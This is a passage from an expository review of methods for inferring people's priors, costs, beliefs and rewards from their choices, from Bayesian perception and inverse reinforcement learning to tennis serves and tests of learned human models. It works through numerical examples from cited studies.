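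Now suppose the researchers blur the clips until σ is 2, so the weight falls to 0.5. For simplicity, suppose Farid still adds exactly 1 centimetre.

| | Prior mean | Cost shift | Offset at weight 0.8 | Offset at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Farid | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |

The prior's share of the offset has grown from 0.2μ₀ to 0.5μ₀ while the cost shift has stayed the same, so dividing the increase in the offset by 0.3 gives the prior mean. This is 3/0.3 = 10 for Elena and 1.5/0.3 = 5 for Farid. A learned human model that used Elena's numbers for Farid would overestimate his reports on blurred clips by 1.5 centimetres.

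The calculation works only if the prior and the cost shift are the same for clear and blurred clips. If blur made Farid more cautious and he added 2.5 centimetres instead of 1, his offset would be 5 and he would again look like Elena. His prior could also change, for instance if he came to think that blurred clips usually show misses. The calculation also requires Farid to realise that he sees blurred clips less well. If he kept giving his measurements a weight of 0.8, his offset would stay at 2, but the researchers could detect this because the slope wouldn't change either.

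Farid's shift may change even if his attitude to errors stays the same. Suppose an underestimate is a fixed number of times as bad for him as an equally large overestimate, and both get worse with the square of the error. The best shift is then proportional to his remaining uncertainty, whose standard deviation rises from 0.89 to 1.41 centimetres when the clips are blurred. His shift would rise from 1 to 1.58 and his offset to 4.08, and the simple calculation would put his prior mean at 6.9 instead of 5. Researchers can avoid this error by assuming a constant cost function instead of a constant shift, and working out the best response at each noise level.

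### Fitting priors and costs together

Working out the best response is slow for most cost functions, because there is no formula for it. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, trained a neural network to compute it. The network takes a measurement and values for the prior, the noise and the costs, and returns a response. They trained it to lower the expected cost of its responses, so they didn't need examples with known solutions. They then used the network to find which values best explain a person's behaviour. Training took 10 minutes, and analysing a typical set of 60 trials took 10 seconds.

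One test of the method used a simulated person who tends to stop short of targets. The person might expect targets to be near, or might be avoiding overshoots, which in this simulation cost about 2.4 times as much as undershoots of the same size. The method's range of plausible values included the true ones, but its estimates of the prior mean and the cost asymmetry were strongly correlated, because a change in one could largely offset a change in the other. Across 100 simulated data sets, fixing either parameter at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate. With real people, researchers rarely know the true value, and fixing one parameter at a wrong value introduces error into the estimate of the other. For example, anyone who assumed that Farid had no cost shift would conclude from his clear clips that his prior mean was 10.

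Varying the noise made the estimates more precise in simulations where Straub and colleagues replaced the asymmetric cost with a cost of effort, which also makes people stop short. They could estimate both the prior mean and the effort cost precisely from 45 trials at each of two noise levels, while estimates from 90 trials at a single level were less certain and more strongly correlated.

Even when the costs are known, the weight w isn't enough to separate sensory noise from prior beliefs. It depends only on the ratio of σ to σ₀, so someone with sharp vision and a narrow prior can have the same weight as someone with poor vision and a broad one. The spread of their responses isn't enough to distinguish them either, because it also includes variation from imprecise movements. In one test, the researchers therefore had to set σ to its true value. With a real person, they could measure σ separately,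 for example with a forced choice between two stimuli.

The researchers also analysed data from people throwing bean bags, sliding a virtual puck and producing a set force. One participant threw too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones, and the estimated prior mean was close to the actual average distance of 2.15 metres. But for a participant in the force task, the estimated prior mean varied greatly with the assumed cost function, so a prior estimated from a task like this can't be trusted without evidence about the costs.

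Earlier work is a concern because researchers have usually assumed squared-error costs. In *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) reanalysed various published data sets and found that the best-fitting cost functions were always asymmetric and never squared-error. Most of them also included effort. In most tasks, the recovered priors were close to the distribution of stimuli, which suggests that the method recovers something real, although people's priors need not match the stimuli.

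Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, studied a large family of Bayesian observers. If researchers know the cost function, choices or estimates can in principle reveal both the prior and the encoding, which is how precisely the person's senses represent each stimulus. If they don't know it, they may be unable to separate the prior from the costs unless they have data from several levels of noise, either in the stimulus or inside the observer. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* adds that, in practice, reliable recovery often requires several noise levels even when a model is identifiable in principle.

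### Why judgements can lean away from the prior

The formula for Elena's estimate always shifts it towards the prior, but real judgements can also be biased away from what is common. Vertical and horizontal lines are especially common, yet people often see a slightly tilted bar as more tilted than it is. An observer who assumed that biases always point towards the prior would wrongly conclude that these people expect tilted bars.

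The explanation involves efficient coding, the idea that the senses represent common stimuli more precisely than rare ones. Suppose that tilts of 2, 5 and 10 degrees are equally far apart on a person's internal scale because the scale is stretched near vertical. If the scale is perfectly efficient, every part of it is used equally often, so a reading of 5 degrees is as likely to have come from a tilt one step closer to vertical as from a tilt one step further away. If the probabilities are 25% for 2 degrees, 50% for 5 and 25% for 10, the best estimate is the average, 5.5 degrees. This is further from vertical than the reading, even though the person knows that small tilts are more common.

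Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, give a general formula for the bias of an observer who minimises squared error. When noise is low and the stimulus is far from the ends of the scale, it reduces to

bias ≈ (1/J)′ + (1/J) × (log p)′

Here p is the prior, the prime means the rate of change as the stimulus increases, and J measures the precision of the encoding, so 1/J is roughly the variance of the noise. The first term pushes estimates away from stimuli the person encodes precisely, and the second pulls them towards stimuli the person expects. Under efficient coding, J is proportional to p², so for some constant c the first term is −2cp′/p³ and the second is cp′/p³, which makes the push twice as strong as the pull.

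This applies to noise inside the observer. Noise in the stimulus itself, such as a blurred image, doesn't follow the stretched internal scale, so estimates tend to be biased towards values the prior favours. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (Jeon, Choi and Kwon, 2025) reports both effects in a neural network trained to reconstruct striped patterns, most of them close to vertical or horizontal. Its reconstructions shifted towards these common orientations when the images were noisy, and away from them when the researchers added noise to its internal representation. They hadn't given the network an explicit prior over orientations, so a Bayesian pattern of bias doesn't show that a system stores its prior as a separate quantity.

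Researchers should also be able to use the formula to recover a prior when they know the costs. Suppose the noise variance at some tilt is 4 square degrees and rises by 0.3 for each further degree of tilt. The encoding should then shift estimates outwards by 0.3 degrees. If the measured bias is only 0.1 degrees outwards, the prior must be shifting them back by 0.2. Dividing −0.2 by 4 gives −0.05, so the person's prior falls by about 5% per degree at that tilt. Repeating this along the scale recovers the whole prior. If the researchers had assumed equally precise encoding everywhere, they would have attributed the outward bias to the prior and concluded that the prior rises with tilt.

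A prior would be even easier to recover if it were linked to how people encode stimuli. Wei and Stocker's *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood* argues that efficient coding ties together the prior and the likelihood, which Bayesian models otherwise leave formally unconstrained. Researchers could then infer a prior just from how well people tell neighbouring stimuli apart. But the link may not hold, as Tong and colleagues found for judgements of probability.

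### Changing which stimuli are common

People tend to overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones. Tong and colleagues analysed data from 86 people who judged what percentage of the dots in a display had a certain colour, and found that this bias came mainly from an encoding that was most precise near 0% and 100%. They hadn't assumed this pattern of precision when fitting their model. They found the same pattern in data from 75 people who priced lotteries and 153 people who chose between gambles. This complicates the use of lotteries to measure utilities, because people may not perceive a stated probability of 10% as 10%.

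A new dot experiment with 26 people tested whether the prior and the encoding were separate. Most displays had proportions near one of two peaks, which were equally far from 50% and differed from person to person. Suppose someone's peaks are at 30% and 70%. If only their prior follows the displays, estimates near 30% should move towards it, so they should overestimate 25% and underestimate 35%. If their encoding also matches the prior, as strict efficient coding requires, encoding will be most precise at the peaks and the estimates will move away from them.

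People's estimates moved towards the peaks. The prior the researchers recovered had two peaks in about the right places, and the encoding was still most precise near 0% and 100%. A rival model in which estimates move towards a single anchor couldn't reproduce this pattern.

The analysis assumes that people minimise squared error, so it doesn't measure costs. However, a fixed cost function is unlikely to explain biases that reverse around peaks chosen separately for each person. The experiment is a good check on the method because the researchers knew what prior people should have learned. It provides weaker evidence about the priors people brought with them, which the new displays may have overwritten.

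Priors can change slowly. According to *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple timing priors*, people who respond only by pressing a key can need about 1,000 trials to learn separate priors for two sets of time intervals. Until then, they behave as if all the intervals came from one distribution. So a bias that persists for a few hundred trials after the stimuli change may still come from a prior.

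A change in behaviour might also come from something simpler than a prior. *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* considers the possibility that people use feedback to learn which answer to give for each measurement, without learning how common the stimuli are. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, tested this by switching between combinations of prior and cost that call for the same responses, like the combinations for Elena and Farid on clear clips. After the switch, someone who represents the prior and the costs has to relearn both and may respond differently in the meantime, while someone who has learned only the responses has no reason to change them. The results supported the Bayesian account when people timed intervals but not when they adjusted their movements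 to a rotated display, although both tasks had been standard examples of Bayesian behaviour.

### One person's beliefs about continuity

Glasauer and Shi (2022), in *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases*, tried to infer each participant's belief about how successive durations are related. Fourteen people saw a disk for between 0.4 and 1.9 seconds, then tried to hold down a key for the same length of time. They each did this 400 times, with the durations in random order. Someone who thinks the durations are independent should use the same prior on every trial, while someone who thinks they change gradually should expect the next duration to resemble the last.

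Both people's answers will lean towards the average, but only the second person's will depend on the previous trial. If c is the weight on the prior, an observer who uses the last estimate as the next prior mean follows

estimate now = (1 − c) × duration now + c × previous estimate

The previous estimate includes the previous duration with a weight of 1 − c, so the previous duration affects the current answer with a weight of c(1 − c). Two participants had a c of about 0.42, for which this rule predicts a weight of 0.24, but their actual weights were 0.03 and 0.17. If the previous disk had lasted 100 milliseconds longer, the first participant's answer would have been about 3 milliseconds longer and the second's about 17 milliseconds longer.

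Differences in sensory noise can't explain this under either rule, because noise changes c but not the dependence that goes with it. Glasauer and Shi therefore proposed a model in which people believe that durations vary around a drifting average. People can differ in how much drift they expect. On data not used for fitting, this model did better for eight participants, while a fixed prior was enough for the other six.

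The same people also reproduced the same durations in an order where the duration changed gradually from trial to trial. The researchers predicted these answers using the values fitted to the random order. Answers leaned less towards the average duration, as predicted, and the mean sizes of this lean and of the dependence on the previous trial did not differ significantly from the predictions. With only 14 people, the test could have missed moderate errors. Still, the model predicted behaviour in a new condition without refitting, which is better evidence than a close fit to the original data. The result also suggests that people kept the same assumptions about continuity in both orders.

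Other processes can also make an answer depend on earlier trials, though. In *A Bayesian and efficient observer model*, Fritsche, Spaak and de Lange (2020) asked 23 people to reproduce the orientation of striped patterns. The previous pattern pulled their answers towards it by up to 1.7 degrees, while the pattern four trials earlier pushed them away by up to 1.1 degrees. Some of the push lasted about two minutes. In another experiment, the push was about twice as strong when the two patterns appeared in the same place, but the pull hardly depended on place. The researchers attribute the pull to a belief that the world is stable, and the push to an encoding that adapts to recent stimuli. If something similar happens with durations, the participant with a dependence of 0.03 might believe in continuity as much as the other participant, but adapt more strongly.

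The effect might also arise after perception. In *Post-perceptual decision determines the direction of serial dependence in visual perception*, Chen, Ha and colleagues (2026) attribute the direction of such effects to decisions people make after perceiving the stimulus. In the timing task, people might tend to repeat part of their last key press, which would be a response bias. Replacing "estimate" with "key press" in the formula above describes this habit, so it predicts almost the same answers as a belief in continuity, whether the durations come in random or gradual order. Researchers therefore can't use the successful prediction to distinguish the two explanations, but they could have people watch some disks without reproducing their durations. A belief in continuity should make the next answer depend on a disk that the person only watched, whereas a habit of repeating key presses should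 not.

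## Inferring beliefs from sequences of actions

In most of the experiments described so far, a trial ended when the person answered, but in daily life one action often changes what the person can do next. Someone who drives past two petrol stations to reach a third is acting on a wish to save money and on beliefs about prices, queues and how far the fuel will last. Researchers can therefore learn more about beliefs from a sequence of actions than from a single answer, but the sequence also depends on more things that they can't observe.

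### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of actions and infers the rewards that would make them sensible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this method together with a branch of economics in which economists independently developed much the same mathematics.

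Both fields describe a decision-maker who is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and expects to move to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A discount factor β between 0 and 1 says how much future rewards count. The long-term value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of being in state s′ and choosing well from then on. The probability of each action then follows the formula Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips, with Q in place of the summed rewards. Researchers guess the rewards, work out Q, calculate how probable the recorded actions would be, and adjust the guess until they can't improve the fit.

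The method can predict well. Rawat and Rust describe an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes it had not been fitted to. A later application used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Researchers often assume that people's beliefs p match how the world really works. If someone is mistaken, this assumption can make the inferred rewards wrong. For example, Grace takes a tunnel to work on 73% of mornings and a bridge on the rest, so the tunnel's Q is one unit higher. The tunnel takes 30 minutes and the bridge 20, and each minute lowers Q by 0.1 units. An analyst who assumes that she knows these times will infer that she dislikes the bridge by 2 units, enough to outweigh the time it saves and leave the tunnel one unit ahead. But if Grace wrongly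 thinks the bridge takes 40 minutes, she needn't dislike it at all. A sign showing the true times would distinguish the two explanations, because a mistaken Grace would cut her use of the tunnel to 27% of mornings, while a Grace who dislikes bridges would still take it on 73%.

### Inverse rational control

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) assumes that an agent understands the structure of its task and acts well given its own beliefs, but may be wrong about the task's numerical parameters. It then searches for the agent's beliefs and rewards together.

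Their simulated animal looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. Food is worth 1 unit, opening a box costs 0.3, and moving between the boxes costs 0.4. The method has four steps:

1. Describe the task by a set of parameters, such as how often food appears, how reliable the colours are, and what each action costs.
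2. For a candidate set of values, work out how the agent's beliefs would change with everything it sees, and which action would be best for each belief.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are if the agent has those values.
4. Adjust the values to make the actions more probable, and repeat.

The agent's beliefs at each moment are hidden too, so Wu and colleagues alternate between estimating the beliefs from the current parameter values and using those estimates to improve the parameters.

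In the first box, food appears with a probability of 15% per time step and disappears with a probability of 5%. The simulated agent wrongly assumes 20% and 10%. After it empties the box, it knows that no food is left. If we ignore the colours, its later beliefs follow

next belief = belief × (1 − chance of disappearing) + (1 − belief) × chance of appearing

| Steps since emptying the box | Agent's belief that food is back | Correct probability |
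|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 34% | 27% |
| 3 | 44% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 67% |

Suppose the agent opened the box once its belief exceeded 30%, when the expected food outweighs the cost of opening. It would open after two steps, while an agent with correct beliefs would wait for three. But an agent with correct beliefs and an opening cost of 0.25 would also open after two. The timing of these visits can't distinguish a wrong belief from a low cost, so the method also depends on the rest of the record, such as how the agent reacts to each colour and how it treats the second box. Wu and colleagues report that they recovered the simulated agent's beliefs and rewards. They assumed that the observer sees the same colours as the agent, which is reasonable only if the agent's uncertainty comes mostly from the colours and not from noise in its senses.

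Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to continuous movement. In their task, a target called a firefly flashes briefly in a virtual world. The agent has to travel to where the firefly was and stop, relying on a noisy sense of its own motion. An agent that overestimates its speed by 25% will stop 4 metres along a 5-metre path, thinking it has arrived.

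Solving this task afresh for every candidate set of beliefs and rewards would take too long, so the researchers trained neural networks to act well across the whole range of candidates, much as Straub and colleagues did for single judgements. They then searched for the candidate that best explained an agent's path. They tested the method on simulated agents in one- and two-dimensional versions of the task. The estimated parameters were close to the true ones, with errors about as large as expected from the limited data. The method also reconstructed each agent's beliefs from moment to moment, closely matching where the agent actually thought the firefly was.

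These tests check parameter recovery on simulated agents that act as the method assumes. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring both rewards and beliefs about how the world works is ill-posed in general, and becomes solvable only if researchers restrict the possible explanations enough. They also point out that a good fit to a real animal wouldn't show that the animal belongs to the assumed family of agents. If an animal stopped short out of habit, the method could still attribute its path to a wrong belief about speed or a strong aversion to moving.

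### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust explain why such restrictions are necessary. The smallest interesting case has two states and two actions. For example, a van is in good or poor condition, and each month its owner decides whether to have it serviced. Even if we watched forever, we would learn only two independent numbers, how often the owner services the van when it is in good condition and how often when it is in poor condition, but we would want to infer many more.

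| Unknown | How many |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | 1 |
| Beliefs: chance of a good van next month, for each condition and action | 4 |
| Rewards, if we already know the reward of one action in each state | 2 |
| Total | 7 |

If all four rewards are unknown, there are 9 unknowns in total. Rawat and Rust's general formula gives 11 because it counts the chances of a good van and of a poor van next month separately, although each pair must add up to 1. With any of these counts, the two choice probabilities are too few to determine the unknowns.

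Two hypothetical van owners, Hugo and Iris, both have a discount factor of 0.9 and service a good van 10% of the time and a poor van 60% of the time.

| | Hugo | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that a poor van will be good next month, with and without a service | 90%, 10% | 50%, 10% |
| Believed chance that a good van will still be good next month, with and without a service | 90%, 70% | 90%, 80% |
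| Cost of a service | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Extra monthly benefit of a good van over a poor one | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Iris thinks that servicing does half as much good as Hugo thinks it does, but she cares more about having a good van, so the two differences cancel out. If a mechanic convinced them both that Hugo's figures were right, Hugo would still service a poor van 60% of the time, but Iris would do so about 81% of the time. As with Ana and Ben, a learned human model that assigned Hugo's numbers to Iris would fail to predict this change.

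An even stranger explanation also fits, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of how often the owner takes it. Servicing a poor van is worth log 0.6, or −0.51, and leaving it alone is worth log 0.4, or −0.92. The future then has a value of zero in either state, so the owner's beliefs about it don't affect the choices, and every set of beliefs fits equally well. Rawat and Rust use this example to show that rewards can fit behaviour perfectly and still be wrong.

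Researchers can make progress by assuming values for some of the unknowns. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which researchers can estimate from records of what happened. If they also know the discount factor and the reward of one action in each state, they can work out the remaining rewards. This doesn't help researchers measure beliefs, because it assumes them. Researchers can also observe the same person in two environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this makes rewards identifiable, up to a constant, if the states of the two environments change in sufficiently different ways. But researchers still have to know what the person believes about each environment.

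They could instead fix the rewards and solve for the beliefs. For the van owner, they would still have four unknown beliefs and only two choice probabilities, so they would also have to assume something about how the beliefs are related. Rawat and Rust give professional tennis as an example of a setting where such assumptions are plausible.

### What tennis players believe about their serves

A serving tennis player wants to win the game, so researchers can set the reward to 1 for winning it and 0 for losing. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues used this reward in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024) to infer what elite players believe about their own serves. They focused on ten pairings of players such as Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, and recorded whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body.

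The player's beliefs concern the chance that a serve in each direction lands in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does. These chances can depend on the score and on where the player served before. Letting every probability vary freely would require thousands of parameters, but most pairings had only 100 to 200 service games, so the researchers described all the probabilities with 32 parameters.

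They first estimated the actual probabilities from what happened after each serve, without assuming that players choose well. They then fitted models in which the server picks the best direction given their beliefs, apart from small random influences on each serve. One model assumes that players try to win the whole game, another that they try to win the current point, and a third that they try to win on the current serve, ignoring that they may get a second one.

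A made-up example shows how serve directions can reveal beliefs. Suppose a player wins half the points that go to a second serve. When the player serves left, the first serve goes in 60% of the time and the player then wins 75% of rallies, so the chance of winning the point is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. When the player serves right, the first serve goes in 70% of the time and the player then wins 60% of rallies, which gives 0.57. A player who knew this would nearly always serve left. If the player serves in both directions about equally often, the model has to infer beliefs that make the two options almost equal. For example, it could infer that the player believes the chance of winning a rally after a first serve to the left is about 62%, not 75%.

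Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data. The actual chances of winning seemed to differ between serve directions, but under the inferred beliefs they were much closer to equal. They calculated that if Nadal had always served in the best direction against Djokovic, his chance of winning a service game would have risen from 71% to about 92%, provided that Djokovic didn't adapt. They concluded that elite players serve suboptimally mainly because they have wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than because they can't work out the best serve.

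The inferred beliefs depend heavily on what the researchers assume the player wants. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Federer. Assuming he was trying to win each point, his inferred beliefs imply a win rate of 81%, but assuming he was trying to win the whole game, they imply only 64%. The reward is uncertain even in tennis, where everyone knows what counts as winning. The model of players who try to win the game fitted best for only one of the ten pairings, the point model for four, and the single-serve model for three. For the other two, a purely descriptive model fitted better than all three.

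The conclusion that players choose well given wrong beliefs is also partly built into the method, which looks for beliefs that make the observed serves sensible. If a player served to the right out of habit, the method could attribute this to a belief that serving there works well. Anderson and colleagues fitted the same 32 parameters to both the directions and the outcomes of the serves, so each estimate is a compromise between what players seem to believe and what happened.

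The evidence that some directions were better than others is also open to question. Earlier studies generally found equal win rates for serves to the left and right. Anderson and colleagues rejected equal chances of winning a point for nine of the ten pairings when they let the chances depend on the directions of previous serves, but for only two when they didn't. Yet for eight of the ten pairings, they found no significant evidence that previous serves affected the outcomes. They suggest that receivers may adjust their position and cancel the effect. The predicted gains held up when they varied the estimated probabilities at random, but that check can't show whether the model includes the right influences.

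### Values or irrationality

All these methods assume that people choose fairly well given their beliefs. It would be better to learn from the data how people turn their goals into actions, including their systematic mistakes. However, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, a person's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to determine how that person turns goals into actions.

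They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is a rule for turning rewards into actions. A sensible explanation of what Hugo does might be that he wants a reliable van and money in the bank, and plans quite well but puts off unpleasant tasks. Besides the account with opposite goals and perverse planning, two others predict exactly the same actions:

- He plans perfectly, and the only thing he values is doing whatever he in fact does.
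- He values nothing, and acts this way regardless of his goals.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these two alternatives, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. Any explanation that reproduces Hugo's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that lists what he would do. The two alternatives need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible explanation must also separate his goals from his tendency to put things off, which probably makes it longer.

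One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with built-in concepts such as "wants" and "forgets", the sensible explanation might be the shortest. That may be close to how people understand each other, but choosing such a language means deciding in advance, without evidence from the behaviour itself, which explanations are natural.

We could also study people in situations where we already know their goals. If tennis players want to win, we can learn how they plan from their serves, and then use that to infer their goals elsewhere. This is a good strategy, but it assumes that the players do want to win and that they plan the same way off the court. Observing people in more environments doesn't remove the need for assumptions either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in all of them and still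 needs assumptions.

Researchers can still make useful inferences if they add such assumptions. Inverse rational control, for instance, considers only agents that plan well, which rules out a Hugo with opposite goals. Its estimates of his beliefs are therefore only as trustworthy as the assumption that he plans well.

### Distorted outcomes

A person may also hold wrong beliefs because they misperceive the results of their actions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an AI system that watches a user's choices could detect this. Such a system may take the choices as evidence of the user's preferences when the user has misjudged how well each option works.

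In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with fixed but unknown probabilities. The user starts with beliefs about each option's success rate and updates them by Bayes' rule after every result. To choose, the user randomly draws a success rate for each option from these beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. The user therefore chooses options that seem good more often, but still tries uncertain ones.

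Suppose Jonas has two options, which succeed 70% and 40% of the time. He recognises a success with probability u = 0.8 and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v = 0.1. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, he perceives a success with probability uμ + v(1 − μ):

First option: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59

Second option: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.38

Another person, Karin, sees every result correctly, but her options succeed 59% and 38% of the time. If she and Jonas start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, their first choices have the same probabilities. Whichever option they take, they are equally likely to perceive a success, so their updated beliefs and next choices also have the same probabilities. The same reasoning applies to each later choice, so every possible sequence of choices is as probable for Jonas as for Karin.

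Biechy and colleagues prove this for any number of options and any fixed u and v. Any test based only on choices must therefore be wrong at least half the time for one of the two users. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, standard classification methods did no better than guessing.

The confusion can have serious consequences. If Jonas recognised only 30% of successes and mistook 80% of failures for successes, he would perceive success rates of 45% for the first option and 60% for the second. He would come to favour the second option, although it is worse, and a system that saw only his choices could reasonably conclude that it was better for him.

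### When the observer knows the outcomes

The theorem requires that the observer sees only actions and doesn't know how often the options succeed. An observer who knows that the true rates are 70% and 40% can rule out Karin's world of 59% and 38%. An observer who sees the results as they happen can also learn which world the user is in, because over 100 uses of the first option, Jonas would have about 70 real successes and Karin about 59. In the researchers' simulations, an observer who saw the payoffs became increasingly sure which user it was watching, while one who saw only the actions learned nothing.

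Knowing the true rates could even reveal the distortion itself. Suppose the observer watched many users like Jonas, and could infer from how quickly they settled on an option that they perceive success rates of 59% and 38%. Then

u − v = (0.59 − 0.38) / (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.7

v = 0.59 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1

so u is 0.8. In practice, the perceived rates would be hard to estimate, because a user who settles on the first option early provides little information about the second. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the users' initial beliefs and how they choose. Still, developers can often find out what really happened. In a simulated task like the robot hand's, for example, they can check whether the hand was touching the ball. They would then no longer have to consider a world in which the evaluator was right.

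### Testing for confirmation bias

An observer that doesn't know the outcomes might be able to control them. Biechy and colleagues study this for confirmation bias, which they model as a distortion that grows with the user's confidence. In their model, the user always recognises a success, but recognises a failure with probability at most C × (1 − e)ᵖ, where e is the success rate the user expects. C and p are constants, and p is greater than 1. If C is 1 and p is 2, a user who expects success half the time recognises at most 25% of failures, and one who expects it 90% of the time recognises at most 1%.

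Users like this can get stuck on a worse option. Each failure they mistake for a success makes them more confident, so they notice even fewer failures afterwards. In one set of simulations, the best option succeeded 80% of the time, but 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck on one that succeeded only 50% of the time.

To detect the bias, the observer makes one option fail every time the user chooses it. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In the main test, the user begins as confident as someone who had seen five successes and one failure. The user's expected success rate is then the number of perceived successes divided by perceived results.

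| User | Expected success rate before the test | After 16 forced failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 5/6, or 83% | 5/22, or 23% |
| Biased, perceives every failure as a success | 5/6, or 83% | 21/22, or 95% |

If the observer could make the user take this option every time, it needed 16 failures to identify the user's type with 95% accuracy. If it had to wait for the user to choose the option, it needed 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had fewer than 10 forced failures on average because they soon stopped choosing it.

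These figures are for a user with an extremely strong bias. With the C of 0.01 used in the test, a user with an 83% expectation recognises only one failure in 3,600. The method still worked when C was 3 and the user initially recognised one failure in 12. But when C was 4 and the user initially recognised one in nine, an observer who couldn't force choices failed to reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the user is already so confident that they will probably never notice a failure, and the observer knows what an unbiased user with the same initial beliefs would do.

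The test can fail completely for fixed distortions like Jonas's. If v is 0, he misses some successes but always recognises a failure, so forced failures look the same to him as to Karin and the test cannot distinguish them. With his v of 0.1, he would mistake an average of 1.6 of the 16 failures for successes. Starting from the same 83% expectation, he would end at about 30%, compared with 23% for an unbiased user. The two are no longer equivalent, but they would behave so similarly that the test would probably need many more failures to tell them apart. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work best here. They also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching, since their impossibility proof covers only fixed distortions.

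Biechy and colleagues haven't tested the method on people. A person might keep choosing a failing option out of habit, or because they suspect someone is tampering with the results, and the test would count either as confirmation bias. Sixteen failures in a row would also drive many users away. The researchers say real systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that studies should use low stakes, consent and counter-evidence that participants can check.

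Comparing many users might reduce the need for interventions. If they all face the same options, the observer might be able to infer how good the options are from the users' combined choices, and would then need to test only the few users it couldn't classify. But the observer has to know that the users share an environment. If each user could be in a different one, a population of people like Jonas could behave exactly like a population of people like Karin.

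## Testing a learned human model by how well it predicts choices

The models so far mostly had a few parameters with clear meanings, such as a prior mean or the cost of opening a box. A learned human model may have billions of unlabelled parameters, so researchers usually test it on choices they held back when fitting it. The result depends on how those choices differed from the ones used for fitting, and on the highest score any model could have reached.

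### New trials, new people and new tasks

Suppose Leo judges 500 clips of the robot hand. Researchers could fit a model to 400 of his judgements and test it on the other 100, but the model can pass this test by learning habits that only Leo has. They could instead fit it to the judgements of 90 people and test it on ten others who watched the same clips. The model can't pass this test by learning only Leo's habits, but it can still rely on peculiarities of the clips. If nearly everyone approves clip 17, the model can predict that the next person will approve it too, without having learned anything about hands and balls. The hardest test uses a task that isn't in the data, such as judging whether a robot has folded a towel.

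Researchers often score predictions by their negative log-likelihood. If a model gave a probability of 80% to the option the person chose, the penalty is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. At 20%, the penalty is 1.61, and an even guess between two options always gives 0.69. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most.

### Accuracy relative to a person's own consistency

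No model can predict everything Leo does, because he sometimes contradicts himself. Suppose he answers 100 yes-or-no questions, then answers them again two weeks later and repeats 80 of his answers. If a model matches 68 of the original answers, its retest-normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85.

The score of 0.85 overstates how much of Leo's predictable behavior the model has captured, because flipping a coin would match about 50 answers and score 0.63. Counting only matches beyond the 50 expected from guessing gives (68 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.6. Even 0.6 may be too high. If Leo answered "yes" 68 times, a model that always predicts "yes" would also score 0.85, or 0.6 after the correction.

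A score of 1 isn't necessarily the maximum either. Suppose Leo gives his usual answer to each question 89% of the time. His two sets of answers will agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), because he can slip in either set. A model that always predicted his usual answer would be right 89% of the time.

| Predictor | Matches out of 100 | Divided by 80 | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
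| Coin flip | 50 | 0.63 | 0 |
| The model | 68 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Leo, two weeks later | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leo's usual answers | 89 | 1.11 | 1.30 |

The noise ceiling here is 89%. If Leo instead had firm answers to 60 of the questions and chose at random on the other 40, he would still agree with himself 80% of the time, but the noise ceiling would be 80%. Researchers would need more than two answers to each question to tell these cases apart.

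### Centaur

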